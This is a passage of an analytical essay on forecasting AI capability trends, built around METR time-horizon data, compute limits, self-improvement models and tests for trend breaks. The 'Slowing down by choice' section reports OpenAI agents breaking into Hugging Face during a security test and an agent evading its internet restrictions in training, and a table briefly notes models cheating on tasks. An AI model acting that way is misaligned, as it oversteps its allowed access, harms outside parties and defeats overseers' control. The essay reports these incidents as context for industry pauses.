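The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 60-minute figure predates the March 2026 correction and the 12-hour figure follows it. METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. But a correction of up to 20% cannot explain a fourfold difference. Even METR's estimate from the unpublished tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, is more than twice the forecast.

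At a 131-day doubling time, the forecast would have been about six hours, and at 89 days about fifteen. Nobody could have calculated either rate in February 2025, because both depend on models released later that year. A forecaster who gave weight to the early hint of a speed-up in 2024 would have done better than one who relied on the longest record. Unlike the puppy's owner, a forecaster who assumed a seven-month doubling time predicted too little, because growth sped up.

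### A curve with a ceiling

Four days after Opus 4.6 appeared, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit an approaching plateau about as well as exponential growth. They took METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve:

h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and the timing. The estimated inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was written.

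This result implies a low ceiling, twice the curve's value on that date. On the old suite, METR had measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 that August. If the curve passed between those values in June, it levels off between about 3 and 4.5 hours.

Ge and colleagues' curve has a typical error of 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential curve, but they acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They measured errors in minutes, while METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 20-minute error counts the same on a model with a horizon of nearly three hours as on GPT-4, whose horizon is about 5 minutes. The last few models therefore determine most of the curve, and the years when the horizon grew from seconds to minutes have little effect on it. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the curve only on the data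 they had fitted it to.

They also offer a second model, with an explanation of why growth might slow:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The function b represents the basic language model, and r represents the training behind "reasoning" models, so r is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own logistic curve, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

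Here the S-curves multiply rather than add up. The percentage growth rate of the product is the sum of the factors' growth rates, and each of those falls as its factor approaches its ceiling. With a fixed set of factors, the doubling time can therefore only get longer. METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024, which on this theory must mean that a new factor had arrived, and reasoning arrived then. Ge and colleagues say that another breakthrough on that scale would keep the growth going. They call continued exponential growth plausible and leave the chance of a breakthrough for others to judge.

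Later measurements have gone against both curves. In December 2025, METR measured a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite, slightly above the ceiling implied by the simple curve, though with a very wide margin of error. Opus 4.6, measured on the enlarged suite, then reached about three times that ceiling. The change of suite cannot explain the difference, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%. The evidence against the two-part model is that in February 2026 Opus 4.6 had already reached double the roughly six hours that METR's seven-month line gives for July 2026.

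Their caveat protects the theory, much as Pearl and Reed's proviso about changed conditions protected theirs, because a new breakthrough may have intervened. But that breakthrough would have had to be in a model already on sale when the paper came out, so the caveat could not have helped anyone use the forecast.

When people ask for a logistic fit, METR replies that the data show no slowing and that fits to the early part of a logistic curve give very different ceilings. Both points are fair, but the second also means that METR's data cannot rule out a ceiling further up.

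### Experts who expected too little

AI progressed faster than several groups of forecasters expected, just as it progressed faster than the seven-month line. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and it scored 50.3%. They overestimated progress on one of their four tests, which used images altered to fool a model. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

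Forecasts of general AI have moved in the same direction. O'Neill and colleagues note that in 2020, the median forecast on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in 2062. By April 2026, the median had moved to 2032. Neither date has come, so neither forecast has failed, but the forecasters as a group have concluded that their earlier date was too late.

These examples come from tests on which AI did well, and the tests people remember are a biased sample, as are the trends they remember. A forecaster who added a few years of extra progress to every forecast would also have been wrong, for example on Steinhardt's doctored images.

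### AI 2027

The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that speed up AI research until they far surpass people. Its time-horizon curve rises faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date, as the population does in von Foerster's forecast.

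By August 2025 the scenario looked too fast. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, reported METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes. One reader replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours at the end of the year, and that an eightfold improvement on GPT-5 was unlikely by then. Another pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of August, but the best score was about 75%.

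Both were right about 2025. But Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as four hours, and METR evaluated that model in March 2026. On this measure the scenario was a few months early, which is a small error for a forecast of a tenfold rise. (METR had changed its suite in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.)

Naam thinks the scenario is much further off, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their models complete tasks their own researchers assign. From these, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as high, and by his figures the original scenario is more than 100 times too high. Some of the gap was predictable, because a person who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast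 as the newcomers METR times. *AI 2027* had also warned that benchmark times and real ones might differ.

A constant gap would matter less than it seems, since even a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings. Naam replies that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is his most important evidence, but its weakness is that researchers choose which tasks to hand over, whereas METR gives every model the same ones. If researchers give a better model harder or vaguer work of the same length, the success rate can stay flat even though the model has improved. Still, the scenario was about real work, and benchmark scores alone cannot show that AI is speeding up research.

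### Measurements from late 2026

In November 2026, new evidence made some people think that events had overtaken *AI 2027*. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Points on such an index correspond to doublings of the horizon, so doubling the slope halves the doubling time.

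The result depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, and that with public models alone one could still argue that the pace had not changed. He estimates that events are several months ahead of the scenario, and recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

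There are good reasons for caution. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier. Growth in the best score on Epoch AI's index, which covers all companies' public models, had not sped up again by September. The evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it allowed more than one interpretation.

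Forecasters still reacted strongly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who had previously moved his own dates later: "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating this as the expected outcome. Kokotajlo's changes of mind show how sensitive such dates are to a few new data points, since on an accelerating curve a small change in the estimated rate moves the forecast date by years.

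METR has been changing what it measures. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new plot includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This is further evidence against a plateau from July 2026.

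The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results still give some support to Dreyfus's old complaint that steady progress on one kind of problem may not lead to progress on another. But a count of zero useful designs can't show whether the models are getting closer to producing one.

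## What could slow, stop or speed up AI progress?

Developers get better AI models by using more computing power, or compute, and by finding algorithms that need less of it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two as "effective compute" and splits its growth into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the compute. Together, these raise effective compute about elevenfold a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion.

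If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, about three-fifths of the present pace on a logarithmic scale. AI progress would therefore slow rather than stop, provided that algorithms kept improving at the same rate without ever-increasing compute for experiments.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

The dates in the table show when recent growth would run into a limit. They are not forecasts, because growth can slow earlier and people can get round some of the limits.

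| Driver | Recent growth | A limit ahead | Date at that growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold a year | Companies have no more compute to shift from other uses | 2026–2027 |
| Spending by four large companies | 77% a year | World output | 2035–2036 |
| Electricity for the largest data centre | About threefold a year | Average US consumption | 2032 |
| AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | One company's needs require new chip factories | 2029 |
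| Training text | About twofold a year | The usable stock of public text | 2028 |
| Algorithms | 3- to 10-fold a year | None known | |

A company can raise its training compute faster than its total compute by giving training a larger share. In 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI expected such shifts to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for only another year or two. After that, training compute can grow no faster than total compute.

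The total depends on money. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that, after their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is for AI. If their capital spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach $7 trillion in 2030 and $124 trillion in 2035. The world currently produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year. Even if world output grew by 5% a year, the spending would exceed it by 2036.

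This growth must therefore slow, and probably long before 2035. By 2033, spending would exceed all the world's investment, which is about a quarter of world output. The plan for 2026 is already larger than the roughly $580 billion in cash that the four companies' operations brought in during 2025, so they increasingly need to borrow or earn more. But as with the puppy argument, where the elephant plays the part of world output, this calculation doesn't show whether spending will level off at $1 trillion or $10 trillion a year, or what AI will be able to do by then.

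Epoch AI expects a slowdown because larger amounts of compute take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. Investors will want to see whether one round of spending pays off before they fund the next, so the delays add up. If past growth continued, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expects this only around 2035. A single extra year for each tenfold increase would explain less than two years of that delay. Most of the predicted delay therefore depends on investors waiting at every round, and there is little sign of that in the spending plans for 2026.

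Building power plants is another source of delay. In 2025 Epoch AI put the largest AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, at about 300 megawatts. In its September 2026 ranking of data centres, the largest was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site kept tripling every year, by 2032 it would use as much electricity as the whole United States does now, but this trend has only two data points. Supplying enough power will become difficult sooner, because Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build, and a site that triples every year grows at least ninefold in that time.

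The total computing power of the world's AI chips doubles every seven months. Manufacturers can raise output for a while by adding equipment to existing factories, which takes about two years. Epoch AI thinks a single company that wanted $300 billion worth of compute would need entirely new factories. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth in 2025, and if that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $300 billion in 2029. For the new factories to be ready by then, construction would have to have started by 2025.

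Text may run out at about the same time. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens. Training is most efficient when data grows with the square root of compute, so if compute quadruples every year, data should double. At that rate, 36 trillion tokens in 2025 becomes 288 trillion in 2028. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, gives a similar date, around 2029, and predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly from about then.

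But public text is only one kind of data, just as silicon dioxide was only one insulator. Models are now also trained on their own attempts at problems, with feedback on whether they succeeded. Genewein and colleagues think data of this kind may get developers past the shortage fairly smoothly. *Slowdown After 2028* is more skeptical and mentions signs that such training mostly brings out abilities a model already had.

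Nobody knows how much more efficient algorithms can become. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some components have obvious limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute, because many improvements help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that progress is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If this is right, better algorithms may stop helping much once compute stops growing.

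### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a compute slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that the search for better algorithms is held up by a shortage of compute for experiments rather than a shortage of researchers. Slower compute growth then affects the horizon twice, once directly and once through algorithms:

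growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here the horizon rises by γ% when training compute rises by 1%, and algorithms improve by r% when experimental compute rises by 1%. With γ at 0.45, r at 0.95 (an estimate for OpenAI) and compute growing fourfold a year, the horizon doubles in just under seven months, which is close to METR's original trend. If the growth rate of compute halves, the doubling time becomes fourteen months.

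The formula requires γ to stay constant as models grow. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off slightly at the top.

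A forecast based on OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, has models reaching a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend implies. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late rather than two.

These dates already look too late, because Whitfill and colleagues started from a seven-month doubling time. If the horizon instead doubles every four months from the 12 hours METR measured in February 2026, it will pass a working month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The speed-up after 2024 is also hard to reconcile with their theory, which would require compute growth to have sped up by a similar factor. Genewein and colleagues describe compute growth as fairly steady over the past decade, though data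 since 2024 are scarce.

### Toby Ord's forecast for 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains recent gains in a way that implies they won't continue. Since 2024, developers have added a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for right answers. This stage at first used so little compute that developers could increase it tenfold and barely raise the total. If RL compute grows from 1% of the compute for the earlier stage of training to 10%, the total rises by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

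Developers also let models work longer on each answer, and they pay for that every time someone uses the model. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord expected little slowing that year but "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He estimated that developers could still increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched the earlier stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He thought scaling might become about half as important as before but did not predict a stop, and he allowed that new ideas could revive it. He also warned that RL mainly improves skills that developers can check automatically, so benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to other skills.

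Some of the replies concern running costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that METR's chart leaves out what the models cost to run, and he found moderate evidence that their hourly costs were rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at the 50% horizon had not risen from one leading model to the next. When it capped spending on each task at 1/32 of what a person would cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. This is good evidence that the trend isn't simply a result of developers spending more to run the models, although it doesn't cover the cost of training.

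Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. At those rates, an answer that needs 30 times as much compute would cost no more within one to two years than the old one did. Epoch AI also thinks that the data on RL scaling is thin and that developers have probably learned to use RL compute more efficiently since the first reasoning models. Ord's estimates of how quickly RL becomes expensive could therefore be far too high or far too low.

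Another forum post, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, accepts most of the details but notes that someone could have made a similar argument in 2023, when gains from the earlier stage of training were slowing. Developers have since found two new uses for compute, RL and longer answers. This is a reason not to be confident in a slowdown, but they may not find a third. Ord's forecast is also useful because it gives a date.

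### AI that improves AI research

AI could also speed up its own development. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

improvement per year = k × A^E

while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. The exponent E is the percentage by which research output rises when A rises by 1%, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before:

| E | Each doubling, compared with the last | If the first doubling takes a year |
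|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | The tenth takes 3.5 years |
| 1.0 | The same | The tenth takes a year |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | Infinitely many fit into 7.7 years |

In ordinary industries, E is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, and progress continues only because firms keep adding researchers. AI adds a second route, since better algorithms make better models, which can then do some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call progress that speeds up by this route alone, without more people or compute, a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

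return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third number is about 6.5, meaning the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient. The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each index point has to add at least about 15% to research effort.

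Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers become about 9% more productive with each point that a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

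The result is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, below their estimate of 9% a point. But they think the fourfold gain behind that 9% is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over the 16 points is only about 4% a point, which is below the threshold for either rate of algorithmic improvement.

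METR found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in pace. The company has also been adding compute, so the speed-up could be real without being self-sustaining.

An acceleration can also be temporary. If training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, most likely in work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster.

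Even a temporary spurt of progress could take AI a long way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the path from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best experts in every field. It assumes that compute doubles every six months, that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and that, with the same compute, models at the end of the path do research ten times as fast as those at the start. In this model, the first half of the path takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Much of this late acceleration depends on the assumed factor of ten.

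### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One version of this idea comes from Nick Bostrom's growth model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it.

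He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder no matter who is looking for them. This is right, but Moore's law continued despite the fall in productivity because the industry put in far more effort. Cunningham and colleagues' condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and depends on whether better AI supplies enough extra effort to compensate.

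Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Physical limits such as energy and the size of atoms will also slow growth eventually. These arguments count against infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up in AI research would matter a great deal to anyone planning for the next few years.

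His argument about measurement is weaker. He notes that exponential increases in compute have produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess, and says that nobody has offered a plausible measure on which performance consistently grows exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. METR has since published a measure on which performance does grow exponentially, the time horizon, although doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily mean doubling intelligence.

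Thorstad is more convincing about the evidence for sustained growth. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, citing the difference between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The same caution applies to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which describes only the recent past. They say that meeting the condition once doesn't mean meeting it forever.

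His argument is therefore strong against the claim that AI will improve without limit, but weaker against the claim that it will reach a nearby threshold. He grants that declining research productivity may matter little for progress of "a hop, skip or a jump". Automating most AI research might need no more than that. Genewein and colleagues also expect limits to bend any such growth into an S-curve, but say nobody knows when those limits will take effect.

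### Slowing down by choice

Developers can also decide to slow down, as several did in 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning (RL) training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

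On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause in all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and in early October it had not announced a restart.

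Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace across the industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among them, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, but outside evaluators don't slow progress by themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On 29 September, six technology companies and President Trump signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

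The short pauses probably made little difference to the trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week delay leaves it about 8% lower than it would have been. Also, when one AI company pauses, its rivals can carry on, whereas in Chesterton's game of "Cheat the Prophet" mankind as a whole ignores the forecast.

Even a pause by every company would delay AI progress by less than the length of the pause if new chips kept arriving. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the whole path takes 18 months without a pause. If all capabilities research stops for a year at the start while compute keeps doubling every six months, research resumes with four times as much compute and runs at twice the pace. The path then takes about 11 months, so the year-long pause delays the end by only about five months. To get the full year's delay, governments or companies would also have to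 stop compute from growing.

Some communities have tried to do that, though usually for their own reasons. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count that found developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, less than an eighth of what the four large companies planned to spend in 2026.

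## How can an extrapolation of capability progress be tested?

Forecasters can start from the same measurements of AI and predict dates that differ by years, and looking harder at the chart won't show which forecast is right. To test an extrapolation, a forecaster can restate it as a claim that later measurements could refute, and can check beforehand which parts of it the existing data support.

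Take the claim that AI models will complete month-long tasks half the time. A working month is about 167 hours, and METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon therefore has to grow 14-fold, which takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings. The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Assumption | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|
| A doubling every 89 days, as among models since 2024 | January 2027 |
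| A doubling every four months | May 2027 |
| A doubling every 207 days, METR's original estimate | Spring 2028 |
| An S-curve with a ceiling below 167 hours | Never |

### Stating the claim

A claim needs a level and a date, since "AI will soon do much longer tasks" can never fail. But even "month-long tasks by May 2027" leaves a lot open:

| Left open | Possible readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
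| The month | 167 working hours or 730 clock hours | 2.1 doublings |
| The success rate | 50% or 80% | 3.3 doublings |
| The kind of task | Software, or operating a computer by sight | 5 to 7 doublings |
| Cheating | Failure or success | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11 hours or over 270 |

At four months per doubling, the first three rows move the date by about nine months, thirteen months and two years, respectively. The third row uses METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives dates for "1 month" that fit a month of clock hours, so they look late compared with the dates above. If cheating counts as success, the claim came true in June 2026.

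A success rate of 50% is also easier to test than a higher one. Moss estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the hard tasks of a given length lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar analysis had produced 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. At 50%, Moss's two definitions of the horizon give the same value.

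One version of the claim that could be proved wrong is that, by 31 May 2027, a publicly released model will complete half of a set of software tasks that each take a skilled newcomer about 167 hours. Cheating would count as failure.

### Does the measure reach that far?

The task suite used to estimate the 12-hour figure has no task longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A forecaster who extends the line to 167 hours therefore assumes both that the trend will continue and that the measure still works for tasks much longer than any in the suite.

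*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult AI models find each of METR's 228 tasks and compares this with the time people need. Difficulty mostly rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the linear relationship should hold for tasks longer than those in the suite, where difficulty may level off again or rise more steeply.

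They also gave each model an ability score that doesn't depend on the straight line. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where the task lengths on its axis are wrong. But the claim about month-long tasks depends on those lengths being right.

The last doubling would barely change a model's score on the old suite. Under METR's formula, with the slope METR found for Opus 4.6, a model with an 83-hour horizon would pass 76% of 12-hour tasks, and one with a 167-hour horizon would pass 83%. Across the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, that is a difference of about two tasks passed.

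Testing the claim directly requires many month-long tasks. If a model passes 10 tasks out of 20, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Because success rate changes slowly with task length, the horizon could then be five times longer or shorter than a month. Narrowing this to a factor of two would take about 90 tasks. If three people attempted each one, METR would have to pay for about 45,000 hours of work. METR's new plot, from November 2026, includes much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates.

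### What has to grow

Listing the drivers of progress shows whether a predicted date requires them to grow faster than anyone has seen. Whitfill and colleagues' formula, with their estimates for OpenAI, implies that a 14-fold longer horizon needs about 20 times as much training compute, if algorithms also improve. Reaching that horizon by spring 2028 requires compute to grow fourfold a year, which is close to its recent rate. Reaching it by May 2027 requires 11-fold growth a year, and reaching it by January 2027 requires 26-fold.

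Nobody expects compute to grow that fast. A forecaster who gives either of the earlier dates therefore has to name another driver, such as reasoning training or AI's own contribution to research, and explain why it will last through nearly four more doublings. Such a driver probably exists, because the horizon grew faster than the formula allows in the year to February 2026. The formula's dates are reliable only if it accounts for the causes correctly.

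### Curves that agree about the past

Moss fitted four curves to METR's data, and all four fit about equally well. Ability reaches one month (in clock hours) in September 2028 if it grows steadily, in November 2027 or January 2028 if it speeds up, depending on how, and almost never if it levels off. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like von Foerster's, but the data did not constrain that date.

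A close fit to past data is weak evidence for a complicated curve. A curve with an extra parameter fits at least as well as the same curve without it, because the extra parameter can be set to zero. Ge and colleagues concede this about their two-part model, which has more parameters than METR's exponential. A hold-out test is fairer, because an extra parameter that only fits noise in the early data will usually make the forecast worse.

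A reader can do such a test by hand for the horizon. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 knew only the horizons of GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), METR's seven-month doubling time, and its remark that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months since 2024.

| Curve | GPT-5, August 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in minutes | 1 h 13 min | 1 h 27 min |
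| Doubling every 207 days | 1 h 44 min | 3 h 10 min |
| Doubling every four months | 2 h 32 min | 7 h 8 min |
| METR's measurement | 3 h 34 min | 12 h |

The four-month curve is the closest for both models, and it is closer still on METR's lower figures for them (2 h 18 min and 7 h 11 min). With only two models tested, the next two could favour another curve, but the results already rule out the straight line. They also rule out the plateaus of Ge and colleagues, which Opus 4.6 exceeded.

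A forecaster who wants to know about next year's models has to hold out the latest models from the fit and predict their results. Published tests have held out other things. METR compared about a dozen ways of calculating a horizon, and tested each by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. One of the simplest methods, in which all models share the same slope, predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian then improved on it with a flexible curve that all models share. METR had gained nothing from a separate flexible curve for each model, since extra parameters helped only when there were enough data to estimate them. Nguyen and Fithian's test also held out tasks, and Moss's comparison used results from the same period as the fit, so these tests help only with choosing the best way to measure today's models.

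### How wide the error band should be

A predicted date without an error band doesn't show how little data it is based on. Farmer and Lafond's formula can't provide a usable band for the trend since 2023, because the version that accounts for the noise being estimated divides by zero when there are only three yearly changes.

METR's ranges give a rough substitute. Its 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so the working month would be reached between March and October 2027. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. If both errors are at their extremes, the range widens to December 2026 through March 2028. Both extremes are unlikely to occur together, but the range also assumes that the growth rate won't change, so it isn't too wide.

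### Testing for a break

To test whether a trend has changed pace, one can fit a single straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, then two connected lines that meet at a chosen date. If S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ the sum around the two lines, and n the number of models, then

F = (n − 3) × (S₁ − S₂)/S₂

If the trend never broke, the F-statistic for 15 models exceeds 4.75 one time in twenty. This assumes that the models' errors are independent and that the forecaster chose the break date before seeing the data.

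People ignore the last condition. Someone who sees a bend in the chart in the spring of 2024 and tests for a break there has picked the date where random variation looked most like a break. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure for a search over ten dates is lower, but still well above 5%.

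To allow for this, the forecaster can make a thousand artificial records without a break by adding random errors, of the size seen in the data, to the single line. A computer then searches each record for its best break date. If fewer than fifty of the artificial records produce an F as large as the real record's, the break is probably real.

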